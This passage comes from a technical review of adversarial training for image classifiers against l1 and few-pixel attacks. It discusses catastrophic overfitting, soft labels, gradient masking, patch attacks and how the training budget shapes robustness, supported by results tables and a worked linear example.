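Zhong and colleagues blame the training loss as well as poor pixel choices. They argue that the loss is less smooth under a pixel budget, so a small change in the weights can abruptly change the gradient that training follows.

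Suppose that, at the current weights, the most damaging perturbation changes pixels in the sky and gives a loss of 2.01, while another changes pixels in the grass and gives a loss of 2.00. A tiny change in the weights can make the grass perturbation the more damaging one. The worst-case loss hardly changes, but its gradient switches to that of the grass perturbation, which may point in a very different direction.

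Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings of the weights, δ₁ and δ₂ the worst perturbations for each, and L_adv the worst-case loss. The paper proves that

$$\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)-\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta.$$

The constant L_θ limits how fast the logits change with the weights. L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the gradients of the logits change with the weights and the image, respectively. When the two weight settings are almost the same, the first term is close to zero, but the second can still be large if the worst perturbation changes abruptly.

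The size of the possible jump depends on the budget. With 120 pixels, δ₁ and δ₂ can change two separate sets of 360 coordinates by 1 each. These are the largest possible distances between two allowed perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image at common training budgets:

| Budget | Sum of absolute differences | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pixels | 720 | 26.8 |
| l1, 24 | 48 | 6.9 |
| l2, 0.5 | 55 | 1.0 |
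| l∞, 8/255 | 193 | 3.5 |
| 1 pixel | 6 | 2.4 |

(For the sums, Zhong and colleagues print 24 for l1 and 1 for l2. Their own formula gives 48 for l1, and an l2 difference of 1 spread over all 3,072 coordinates gives 55. The 120-pixel budget still allows by far the largest jump.)

This argument compares upper bounds, but a larger upper bound does not prove that the real loss is rougher. It also does not explain why the few-pixel loss was rougher in the paper's measurements even with a budget of one pixel, where the largest possible jump is smaller than under l1 or l∞. The size of the change to each pixel may matter more than the distance between perturbations, since the gradient predicts full-range changes poorly.

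Zhong and colleagues estimated the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights and found it higher for one-pixel attacks than for attacks in any of the other norms. They also compared the weight gradients produced by a one-step attack and a much longer one. The average distance between the gradients was 15.8 for one-pixel attacks and less than 0.001 for l1, l2 and l∞ attacks.

However, the few-pixel network in these comparisons came from one-step sAT, which collapses, while the others came from methods that do not, so some of the roughness could be a result of the collapse instead of its cause. An experiment with early stopping provides better evidence. Normally, 20-step sAT stops attacking a training image as soon as the network misclassifies it. Without this rule, the weight gradients became much larger and sAT collapsed even with 20 steps. This links roughness to the collapse within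 a single method, but it does not isolate roughness as the cause, because early stopping also changes the training examples.

### Soft labels and a trade-off loss

Their remedy is to smooth the loss in two ways, the first of which is to use soft labels. The paper bounds how fast the worst-case loss changes with the model's weights, and this bound is proportional to the label weight on classes whose probability rises. A hard label puts all its weight on one class, so the bound can reach its full value. Because the probabilities sum to one, they cannot all rise together, so a soft label with some weight on every class always keeps the bound below its full value.

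The second is a trade-off loss, which mixes the clean and attacked losses:

$$L_{\text{trade-off}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

Only the attacked part can jump when the worst perturbation changes. With the paper's α = 0.75, the jump term in the bound falls by a quarter and the constant term falls from 4L_θ to 3.5L_θ.

The sTRADES loss already combines both ideas. Zhong and colleagues add soft labels from self-adaptive training, which gradually mixes the network's past predictions into the label. Halfway through training, it begins to update each label t with the latest prediction p:

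$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1\,p.$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, that class's share of the label falls from 1 to 0.96, then to 0.924 if the prediction stays the same. The method also gives less weight to images whose labels have become uncertain.

Another addition, adapted from N-FGSM, puts random noise on up to 2k pixels before the attack starts, where k is the training budget. Noise on more pixels may partly make up for the attack's poor choices. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels, all after training with a one-step attack. The two sTRADES columns differ in whether the attack raises the cross-entropy or the KL divergence.

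| Additions | sAT | Trade-off loss | sTRADES, cross-entropy attack | sTRADES, KL attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 2.6 | 31.0 | 55.4 |
| Noise | 0.3 | 17.5 | 46.9 | 55.9 |
| Self-adaptive labels | 29.3 | 30.3 | 61.4 | 59.4 |
| Both | 43.8 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

Soft labels matter more than the trade-off loss, which still collapses when used alone. But the theory does not explain which soft labels work. Ordinary label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the label to the other classes, satisfies the same theorem, but its robust accuracy was 0.0%. The successful methods take their soft labels from the network's own predictions, so these labels may help for some reason other than smoothness.

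#### Comparison with 20-step training

The combination of sTRADES, self-adaptive labels and noise is called Fast-LS-l0. The next table compares its cross-entropy version with 20-step training on CIFAR-10, again at 20 pixels. The Sparse-PGD column gives results for the stronger of the attack's two versions.

| Method | Attack steps | Training time | Clean | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
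|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 20 | 5 h 16 min | 84.5 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sAT, self-adaptive labels | 20 | 5 h 24 min | 80.4 | 74.0 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| sTRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| sTRADES, labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2 | 72.2 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 50 min | 82.5 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 |

Fast-LS-l0 takes less than a sixth as long as the best 20-step method and is only 2.5 points less robust. It is also slightly more robust than the original 20-step sTRADES, but its clean accuracy is 7.3 points lower. Adding the same labels and noise to 20-step sTRADES reduced clean accuracy by about as much, so the loss probably comes from those additions rather than the shorter attack.

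The gap between one-step and 20-step training is sometimes larger. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, the better version of one-step Fast-LS-l0 reached 67.8% robust accuracy against 12-pixel attacks, while 20-step sAT with the same additions reached 77.6%.

The choice of network can matter more than the smoothing. With ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, plain one-step sTRADES reached 71.0% on CIFAR-10, higher than any ResNet result in the table, and Fast-LS-l0 reached 78.6%. One-step sAT still collapsed to 0.8% on ConvNeXt.

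### Gradient masking in the trained networks

Gradient attacks make sAT and sTRADES look far more robust than they are. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, these two networks correctly classified 75 to 84% of test images under the gradient attack Sparse-PGD, but only 35 to 61% under Sparse-RS.

Varying the pixel budget makes the masking in sAT easy to see:

| Pixels changed | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-RS |
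|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
| 10 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| 15 | 77.8 | 47.2 |
| 30 | 72.0 | 19.5 |

Letting the attacker change six times as many pixels lowers accuracy by only 8 points under the gradient attack but by more than 50 points under random search. Athalye and colleagues list such insensitivity to the pixel budget as a warning sign. The gradient also misleads an attacker choosing which changed pixels to restore. The pixels it ranks as least useful are more valuable to the attack than randomly chosen ones, by 36% on the sAT network and 52% on the sTRADES network.

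Training on Sparse-PGD can produce this effect because a network can lower its loss on the attacked images either by becoming robust or by developing gradients that lead Sparse-PGD to harmless pixels. Smoothing the loss seems to reduce the latter. The Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS results differ by 39 points for sAT and 20 for sTRADES, but only 2 for Fast-LS-l0. This makes the 63.0% for Fast-LS-l0 more believable than the 61.7% for sTRADES, although the two figures are almost equal.

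#### Patches inside the pixel budget

Random search also misses many adversarial examples on these networks. Running an early version of GRS for 23,000 steps lowered sAT's robust accuracy to 32.1% and sTRADES's to 55.3%. Patch attacks give a much lower bound.

Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so an attack limited to recolouring two such patches stays within a 20-pixel budget. When Zhong and colleagues tested sTRADES against attacks of this kind, its accuracy was 46.7%, 15 points lower than under sparse-AutoAttack with a free choice of 20 pixels. The gap was larger on ImageNet-100, where sAT kept 61.2% accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack at 200 pixels but only 10.0% against two 10 × 10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels.

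The paper treats the patch results as evidence that adversarial training protects poorly against perturbation types not seen in training. Because these patches fall within both the training and evaluation budgets, they also show that the reported few-pixel robust accuracies are much too high. True robust accuracy is at most 46.7% for sTRADES on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels, and at most 10.0% for sAT on ImageNet-100 at 200 pixels.

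Patches probably succeed on the adversarially trained networks because the search is much easier. There are only about 400,000 ways to place two 3 × 3 patches in a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels. Patches are not stronger against every network, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 1.7% accuracy against the two patches and 0.0% against free pixels.

Some of the robustness on CIFAR-10 has survived every attack tried so far, since 46.7% is far above the 1.7% of an ordinary network. Little robustness remains on ImageNet-100, where the ordinary network kept 4.0% against the patches. Fast-LS-l0 has no published patch results, so its figures also need testing against patches.

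### Transfer between l1 and few-pixel budgets

A network trained against l1 attacks has some protection against few-pixel attacks, but the protection fades quickly as the attacks change more pixels. The table gives Zhong and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 under sparse-AutoAttack. They trained separate sAT and sTRADES networks for each pixel budget, so those rows give a range of clean accuracies.

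| Training | Clean | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, four models | 84.6–92.4 | 22.6–25.0 | 11.3–13.0 | 5.3–6.7 |
| l2, four models | 89.8–95.2 | 30.6–43.8 | 13.8–25.5 | 4.9–14.1 |
| l1, with l1-APGD | 80.7 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| l1, with Fast-EG-l1 | 76.2 | 43.2 | 28.0 | 16.8 |
| sAT | 80.9–86.4 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8–90.3 | 71.6 | 63.7 | 61.7 |

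The l1-trained networks are the most robust of those never trained on few-pixel attacks, despite having the lowest clean accuracies. The best l2-trained network comes close, but it is larger. Robustness falls steeply from 10 to 20 pixels, which is consistent with the l1 training budget of 12. On a mid-grey image, fully changing 10 pixels has an l1 size of 15, only slightly above that budget, while fully changing 20 has an l1 size of 30.

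On CIFAR-100, the two l1-trained networks kept 17.3% and 18.5% accuracy at 10 pixels, about a third of sTRADES's 50.2%. On ImageNet-100, a network trained with Fast-EG-l1 had a clean accuracy of 69.2% and kept 16.6% at 200 pixels. sAT kept far more in the same test, 61.2%, but the patch attack reduced that to 10.0%. The l1-trained network was not tested against patches, so it is unclear which of the two is more robust.

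Robustness does not carry over in the other direction, from few-pixel attacks to l1 attacks. The only direct evidence is the test by Scionis and colleagues described earlier, in which two networks trained against few-pixel attacks kept at most 0.2% accuracy under l1 attacks.

A neural network trained to withstand few-pixel attacks can still be vulnerable to l1 attacks, because the training never makes it resist small changes spread over many pixels, which an l1 attack can use. A linear classifier would not have this weakness on a mid-grey image. There, the convex hull of the 20-pixel changes contains every l1 perturbation of size up to 10, so a linear classifier that withstood every 20-pixel change would also withstand every l1 attack up to that size.

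l1 training covers more of the other budget because the l1 set includes complete changes to a few pixels as well as small changes to many. Even so, a defender who needs robustness at 20 pixels and at an l1 budget of 12 cannot rely on either kind of training alone. Methods that already combine several norms could add Sparse-PGD as one more training attack, but neither paper by Zhong, Huang and Liu tests such a combination.

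## How the size of the training budget shapes robustness

The training budget shapes a classifier's weights, but the finished classifier can be tested at any budget. Jiang and colleagues trained networks against l1 attacks at twice the budget they used for testing, and Zhong and Liu trained networks against few-pixel attacks at six times the test budget. A linear classifier is useful for studying the effect of the training budget because its robustness can be calculated exactly.

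### The l1 penalty on a linear classifier

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of Σwᵢxᵢ. The margin on an example is yΣwᵢxᵢ, which is positive when the prediction is correct. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the margin by yΣwᵢδᵢ. With an l1 budget of ε and no box constraint, the attacker does best to spend everything on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. The worst-case margin is therefore

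$$y\sum_i w_i x_i \;-\; \varepsilon\,\max_j |w_j|.$$

l1 training subtracts ε times the largest absolute weight from every margin. A classifier that puts all its weight on one coordinate pays the full penalty, while one that spreads the same total weight equally over 100 coordinates pays a hundredth of it.

Adversarial training evens out the weights by shrinking one at a time. The attacked example differs from the original only in the coordinate with the largest weight, which the attacker moves by ε against the label. A gradient step on this example changes all the weights as ordinary training would, but it also shrinks the largest one by an amount proportional to ε. Once another weight is the largest, the next attack changes that weight's coordinate instead.

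On images, the box constraint on pixel values stops an attacker from using a budget of 12 on a single coordinate. The greedy rule of Croce and Hein therefore changes the coordinates with the largest weights in turn, about 25 of them on CIFAR-10. Spreading the weight protects a classifier only when it covers more coordinates than the attacker can fully change within the budget. Spreading it over only ten would give no protection, because the attacker could change all ten as far as the box allows.

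### A worked example

Suppose each input has 101 features. Every feature equals the label times a mean, plus independent normal noise with a variance of 1. One feature is strong, with a mean of 3, and the other 100 are weak, with means of 0.2. The features can take any value, so there is no box constraint.

For weights w and means μ, the average margin is Σwᵢμᵢ and the noise in the margin has a standard deviation of √Σwᵢ². Subtracting the attack and dividing by the noise gives a score,

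$$s(w,\varepsilon) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\mu_i - \varepsilon\max_j|w_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

The robust accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below this score. A score of 0 means 50% accuracy, 1 means 84.1%, and 2 means 97.7%.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a score of 3 − ε. One that weights all 101 features equally has an average margin of 3 + 100 × 0.2 = 23 and noise of √101 ≈ 10.05, so its score is (23 − ε)/10.05.

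| l1 budget | Strong feature only: score | Accuracy | Equal weights: score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 99.9% | 2.29 | 98.9% |
| 0.79 | 2.21 | 98.6% | 2.21 | 98.6% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 2.09 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 50.0% | 1.99 | 97.7% |

The scores are equal at ε ≈ 0.79. Without an attack, the equal weights make about eight times as many errors as the strong feature alone, but at a budget of 2, the strong feature alone makes almost nine times as many as the equal weights.

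### The best weights at each training budget

Neither of these classifiers is the best one at a budget of 0 or 2. With a training budget of t, the attacker can in effect subtract a total of t from the 101 means, and does the most damage by lowering the largest means to a common ceiling. The best classifier for that budget weights each feature by its reduced mean.

When the training budget t is at most 2.8, the attacker reduces only the strong feature, so the best weights are 3 − t for that feature and 0.2 for each weak one. At t = 2.8 all the weights are equal, and they stay equal as t grows. At t = 23, the sum of all the means, the attacker can cancel every mean and no classifier does better than chance.

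The table shows how classifiers with the best weights for different training budgets perform at four evaluation budgets, in per cent:

| Training budget | No attack | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.4 | 60.9 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 91.0 |
| 2.8 to 23 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 97.1 |

A classifier trained with too small a budget relies too heavily on the strong feature, so its accuracy drops sharply once the evaluation budget exceeds the training budget. Too large a training budget makes the classifier underuse that feature, so it makes more errors on clean inputs and under weak attacks. In this example, too small a budget is much worse than too large a budget, but only because the many weak features together are almost as informative as the strong one. With fewer weak features, spreading the weight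 across them would reduce accuracy more.

Matching the training and evaluation budgets is always best here, because each row's weights were chosen to maximise accuracy at its own training budget. Training above the evaluation budget could therefore never help a linear classifier if the training attack always found the true worst case and training data were unlimited. Any benefit must come from weak training attacks, limited data or the non-linearity of real networks.

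#### Budgets that leave nothing to learn

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses the l∞ version of this problem, in which the attack reduces the margin by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. It writes the weights as a scale v times a fixed direction, plus a remainder. The logistic loss on the training examples closest to the decision boundary then shrinks roughly like e^(−γv), where γ is the margin these examples have after the attack when the weights equal the fixed direction.

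This formula implies a threshold for the training budget. As long as some direction has a positive γ, training can push the loss towards zero by making the weights larger. Once the budget exceeds the threshold, no direction classifies every attacked training example correctly, and larger weights only increase the worst losses.

The threshold depends on the norm. In the worked example, an l1 attacker needs a budget of 23 to cancel all the means, because the changes to all the features are added together and counted against the budget. An l∞ attacker needs only 3, because it can change every feature by up to the full budget.

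### One network at several evaluation budgets

No one can compute the best weights of a deep network for a given training budget, so the evidence on networks comes from experiments. The simplest is to test one network at several budgets. The table shows the accuracies that Croce and Hein measured on CIFAR-10 under l1-AutoAttack. They trained their own model at an l1 budget of 12.

| Model | Norms in training | Clean | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
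|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | l1 | 87.1 | 70.6 | 60.3 |
| Madaan and colleagues | l1, l2, l∞ | 82.0 | 60.6 | 51.9 |
| Maini and colleagues, average loss | l1, l2, l∞ | 84.6 | 60.3 | 46.8 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | l2 | 91.5 | 44.2 | 26.9 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | l∞ | 88.7 | 16.0 | 4.9 |

The model trained with an l1 budget of 12 loses about 2.1 points of accuracy per unit of attack budget from 0 to 8, and about 2.6 points per unit from 8 to 12. Many test images therefore have adversarial examples well inside the training budget.

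As in the linear example, the best model depends on the evaluation budget. The l2-trained model is 4.4 points more accurate than the l1-trained one on clean images but 26.4 points less accurate at a budget of 8. If accuracy fell linearly between these budgets, the two models would be equally accurate at a budget of about 1.1. The models also differ in their training methods, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the training budget.

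### Networks trained at several l1 budgets

Isolating that effect requires several networks that differ only in their training budget. Kang and colleagues came closest in 2019, when they trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack, each at six or seven budgets. They then tested each network against all 32 combinations of attack and budget. The l1 budgets ranged from 37.5 to 2,400, each double the last, after conversion from the paper's 0 to 255 scale to a 0 to 1 scale. The images have 150,528 coordinates, so the largest budget is enough to change every coordinate by about four brightness levels.

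They chose each range of budgets so that the smallest would barely affect a network trained against it and the largest would either cut accuracy substantially or confuse a person. The choice of range affects the conclusions. When they left out the smallest l1 budgets and the largest l2 and l∞ ones, l1 attacks misleadingly looked stronger than the other two.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, reports the highest robust accuracy that any of the group's l1-trained networks reached at each evaluation budget. The group let the training budget differ from the evaluation budget because this sometimes improved accuracy.

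| ImageNet-100, evaluation budget | Best robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, evaluation budget | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 84.4 | 0.8 | 92.2 |
| 75 | 82.7 | 1.5 | 90.0 |
| 300 | 76.3 | 3.1 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 68.9 | 6.1 | 73.8 |
| 1,200 | 56.4 | 24.5 | 47.4 |
| 2,400 | 36.1 | 97.9 | 35.3 |

These accuracies are probably too high. Both papers used the Frank-Wolfe attack that Tramèr and Boneh found far weaker than SLIDE. They also aimed it at one random wrong class per image, which is harder than causing any error. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy falls by only 12 points when the budget quadruples from 24.5 to 97.9, which may also indicate a weak attack.

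#### Larger training budgets

The follow-up also compares individual training budgets on ImageNet-100. It scores each network by dividing the sum of its robust accuracies at the six evaluation budgets by the sum of the best accuracies at those budgets. A score of 100 would mean that a network matched the best results on average. It reports clean accuracies alongside the scores for the l2- and l∞-trained networks, but not for the l1-trained ones.

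| Training attack | Largest training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against the same norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 300 | – | 70 |
| l1 | 600 | – | 81 |
| l1 | 1,200 | – | 87 |
| l2 | 4.7 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| l2 | 9.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| l2 | 18.8 | 68.3 | 87.7 |
| l∞ | 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 |
| l∞ | 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 |
| l∞ | 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 |

Raising the l1 training budget from 300 to 1,200 increased the score from 70 to 87, which corresponds to a rise in average accuracy over the six evaluation budgets from about 47% to 59%. Three of those budgets are 600 or more, so the average favours networks trained at large budgets. It does not show whether the network trained at 1,200 lost accuracy at an evaluation budget of 37.5.

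An ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 86.7%. The last doubling of the l2 budget reduced clean accuracy by 8.5 points, and the last doubling of the l∞ budget reduced it by 3.7 points. Neither improved the score. l1 training probably also has a point beyond which a larger budget lowers clean accuracy without improving the score, but these scores do not show it.

On CIFAR-10, the group had difficulty training against l1 and l2 attacks with budgets larger than those they report, and they omitted those runs. They suspect the small image size caused the difficulty. The linear threshold may explain why, since a smaller image has fewer coordinates over which to spread the weight.

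No published study seems to have trained networks at a series of fixed l1 budgets with a strong attack and reported clean and robust accuracy for each. The two 2019 papers used a weak attack and drew a random budget below the stated maximum for each batch. Most of their ImageNet budgets are also far above those in later work, such as the budget of 72 used on ImageNet-100. Without such a comparison, the best l1 budget for training with a strong attack is unknown for CIFAR-10 at the usual evaluation budget of 12.

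### The case for training above the evaluation budget

Several of the most robust sparse and l1 networks come from training at a larger budget than the test uses. The argument for doing so can be set out as four claims:

1. A short training attack finds perturbations that are much weaker than the worst case at its budget.
2. The same attack finds more damaging perturbations if its budget is larger.
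3. A network that learns to resist those perturbations also resists the worst ones within the smaller evaluation budget.
4. The gain in robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy and stability.

Attacks with few steps are weak under a pixel budget, where even thousands of steps can miss adversarial examples. A larger budget helps because it makes the choice of pixels less critical. Suppose changing any of 50 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image would help the attacker, and the attack chooses pixels at random. On average, it would choose about one helpful pixel with a budget of 20 and about six with a budget of 120. Zhong and colleagues likewise report that a larger training budget partly makes up for a one-step attack's poor choice of pixels.

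The third claim is the least certain. A network trained with a 120-pixel budget can still be vulnerable to a well-chosen change of 20 pixels, because training includes only the perturbations that the attack finds. A network that withstood every change allowed under the 120-pixel budget would also withstand every 20-pixel change, since the larger budget includes them.

#### Few-pixel training at 20 to 200 pixels

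Zhong and Liu tested the argument by training sTRADES networks on CIFAR-10 at six budgets, with 20 attack steps, and evaluating all of them under sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels:

| Training budget | Multiple of the evaluation budget | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 1 | 34.0 |
| 40 pixels | 2 | 39.7 |
| 80 pixels | 4 | 54.5 |
| 120 pixels | 6 | 61.7 |
| 160 pixels | 8 | 60.2 |
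| 200 pixels | 10 | 55.5 |

Training with a budget of 120 pixels (12% of the image) instead of 20 pixels increased robust accuracy by 27.7 points. This is the best direct evidence for training with a larger budget than the one used for evaluation, because the networks use the same loss and attack. A training budget can also be too large, since accuracy fell by 6.2 points between 120 and 200 pixels. The difference in accuracy between 120 and 160 pixels is small enough that another training run might reverse it.

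These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the patch attacks described earlier reduced accuracy much further for the network trained at 120 pixels. Zhong and Liu did not run patch attacks on the networks trained at other budgets, so part of the improvement could come from stronger gradient masking. Masking is unlikely to explain the whole 27.7 points, however, because Sparse-AutoAttack includes a random search that uses no gradients.

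Robustness also depends on how the training budget is enlarged. Zhong and Liu trained networks against attacks that recolour two 3 × 3 patches, and compared two ways of enlarging the budget. Robust accuracy was 72.3% with more patches of the same size and 67.9% with larger patches covering about the same number of pixels. The additional patches probably worked better because they keep the shape that the evaluation attack uses.

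#### The cost in clean accuracy and stability

Zhong and Liu list only robust accuracy for the six sTRADES networks, so the clean accuracy lost at each budget is unknown. However, the network trained at 120 pixels, six times the evaluation budget, had a clean accuracy of 89.8%, about 4 points below an ordinarily trained one. Training at such a large budget therefore does not have to ruin clean accuracy. This may be partly because one term of the sTRADES loss trains the network directly on clean images.

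sAT has no such term and was less accurate than sTRADES on clean CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet-100, sAT trained at 1,200 pixels and tested at 200 even had a higher clean accuracy than an ordinary network, 86.2% compared with 83.0%. That test used only 500 images, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign of a loss.

With one attack step, sAT paid the full price of a larger budget and gained nothing. Zhong and colleagues trained it at three budgets:

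| Training budget, one-step sAT | Clean accuracy | Sparse-AutoAttack, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| 40 pixels | 70.2 | 0.0 |
| 120 pixels | 32.5 | 0.0 |

The attack's choice of pixels mattered less at the larger budgets, but training collapsed at all three budgets. Zhong and colleagues found that the curvature of the training loss increased with the budget, which fits their view that a rough loss surface makes collapse worse. Even with 20 attack steps, training at 120 pixels diverged without early stopping.

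A larger budget therefore raises robustness only if training remains stable. 20-step sTRADES achieved its best result with a factor of six, but one-step sAT trained with the same factor classified a third of images correctly and had no robustness.

#### Training above the budget under l1

The main l1 example is Fast-EG-l1, which trains at twice the evaluation budget. It takes only one attack step, and a larger budget should help single-step training most.

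Doubling an l1 budget also spreads the perturbation over more coordinates. On random images, the best linear step changes about 25 coordinates at a budget of 12 and about 49 at 24, because the box constraint limits how much each coordinate can change and the extra budget has to go to new ones. When Shirian and colleagues doubled the l1 budget for their 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained network, the attacks also became less dependent on large changes to single coordinates: the selected cap on such changes became tighter in ten cases and stayed the same in eight. A larger training budget may therefore help by training the network on the dense perturbations that narrow l1 attacks miss.

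But the best CIFAR-10 result at an l1 budget of 12 came from a network trained at that same budget. Croce and Hein trained it with ten steps of l1-APGD, and its clean accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 76.2% for the Fast-EG-l1 network. This fits the idea that a larger training budget compensates for a weak attack and matters less when the attack is strong, but the evidence is weak because the two methods also differ in their steps and training recipes. No one seems to have published results for training with l1-APGD at a budget of 24 and testing at 12.

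The evaluation version of l1-APGD also starts with larger budgets, but only to help its search. Its final perturbation is always within the evaluation budget.

#### Weak attacks or limited data?

A larger training budget might also help when the training attack is strong, because it could offset robust overfitting. A network that only just withstands perturbations of a given size on the training images will fail against perturbations of that size on many test images. If it trains on larger perturbations, it can lose some robustness on test images and still withstand the smaller ones.

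The published experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. One test would be to keep the training budget equal to the evaluation budget and lengthen the training attack, for instance from 20 steps to 200. If the main problem is a weak attack, most of the gap between 34.0% and 61.7% should disappear. If it is limited data, the gap should remain, and more training images should reduce it. If the attack is too weak, a defender could strengthen it with more computation instead of accepting the drawbacks of a larger training budget.

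### Mixed and scheduled budgets

Zhong and Liu call training with a larger budget than the evaluation budget a "multi-ε strategy", and Zhong and colleagues use the same name for their fast training. The term does not mean a mixture of budgets, although it suggests one.

For each training batch, Kang and colleagues drew the budget at random between zero and the stated maximum, so the average budget was half the maximum. They report that varying the budget improved performance against smaller perturbations. This is consistent with the linear example, where training at a single large budget lowers accuracy under weak attacks. However, they describe the benefit for their attacks in general and give no separate comparison for l1.

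The budget can also change during training. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced such a schedule and reported better robust accuracy than with a fixed budget, without extra computation. A schedule could also help against l1 or few-pixel attacks, since starting with a small budget might avoid the early instability that large pixel budgets cause, but this is an open question. It is also unclear whether each training image should have its own budget.

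### Why l∞ training does the opposite

Training above the evaluation budget does not work best for every norm. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained l∞ networks at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 brightness levels and tested them all at 8. The smallest and largest budgets gave less robust networks. The paper's best model used a training budget of 4, half the evaluation budget, and kept 59.3% accuracy under the stronger of two 1,000-step PGD attacks. These tests predate AutoAttack, so the exact ranking of the budgets may not hold.

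A more basic difference between the norms is that a larger l1 budget spreads the classifier's weights over more features, while a larger l∞ budget concentrates them on fewer. In the worked example, an l∞ attacker can reduce every feature's mean by the full budget ε at once, so the best weights are max(μᵢ − ε, 0). At ε = 0.2, all 100 weak features get zero weight and only the strong one remains. The resulting classifier keeps an accuracy of 99.7%, compared with 61% for equal weights.

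#### Sparser gradients at larger l∞ budgets

The same tendency appears in deep networks. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several l∞ budgets, with five random seeds, and also examined published ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. On both datasets, larger training budgets gave sparser gradients. Even small budgets that barely affected clean accuracy made the gradients visibly sparser.

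One of their measures counts the gradient entries below a fixed threshold. This partly reflects size, because adversarial training also made the gradients smaller overall, which pushes more entries below any threshold. The Hoyer measure, a ratio that does not change when all entries shrink equally, gives better evidence, and it showed the same trend. It did not rise with l2 training or with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so the effect seems specific to l∞ attacks. (The caption of the paper's first figure describes the trend the other way round, with sparser gradients at smaller budgets, but this conflicts with the measurements.)

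The explanation starts from the fact that, for a small budget ε, the attacker can raise the loss by about ε times a norm of the gradient. Which norm this is depends on the attack:

| Attack | Penalty on the gradient g | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | Σ\|gᵢ\| | favours sparse gradients |
| l2 | √Σgᵢ² | no preference for particular coordinates |
| l1 | max \|gᵢ\| | favours spreading over many coordinates |

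Lunk and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer and a variant of adversarial training. They let the number of training images and hidden units grow while the budget and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. In the limit, training yields a classifier with the lowest possible loss on clean data. Among all such classifiers, it minimises the average penalty on the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity.

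The theorem covers only budgets approaching zero, so it explains why l∞ training favours sparse gradients but not why the gradients become sparser as the budget grows. The support for that trend comes from the experiments and the linear case. The theorem also applies to attacks in any norm, so l1 training should favour gradients without large single entries. This prediction is untested, because the experiments cover only l∞ and l2 training. Measuring the gradients of networks trained at l1 budgets of 6, 12 and 24 would show whether the linear account holds for deep networks.

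If a larger l∞ training budget concentrates the gradient on fewer coordinates, that would help explain why no amount of l∞ training makes a network robust to l1 attacks, since an l1 attacker changes those coordinates first. Kang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they raised the l∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255, the networks' score against l∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but their average score against six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. One of the six was the l1 attack, but the others included simulated fog and snow, so the average does not show how much of the decline came from l1.
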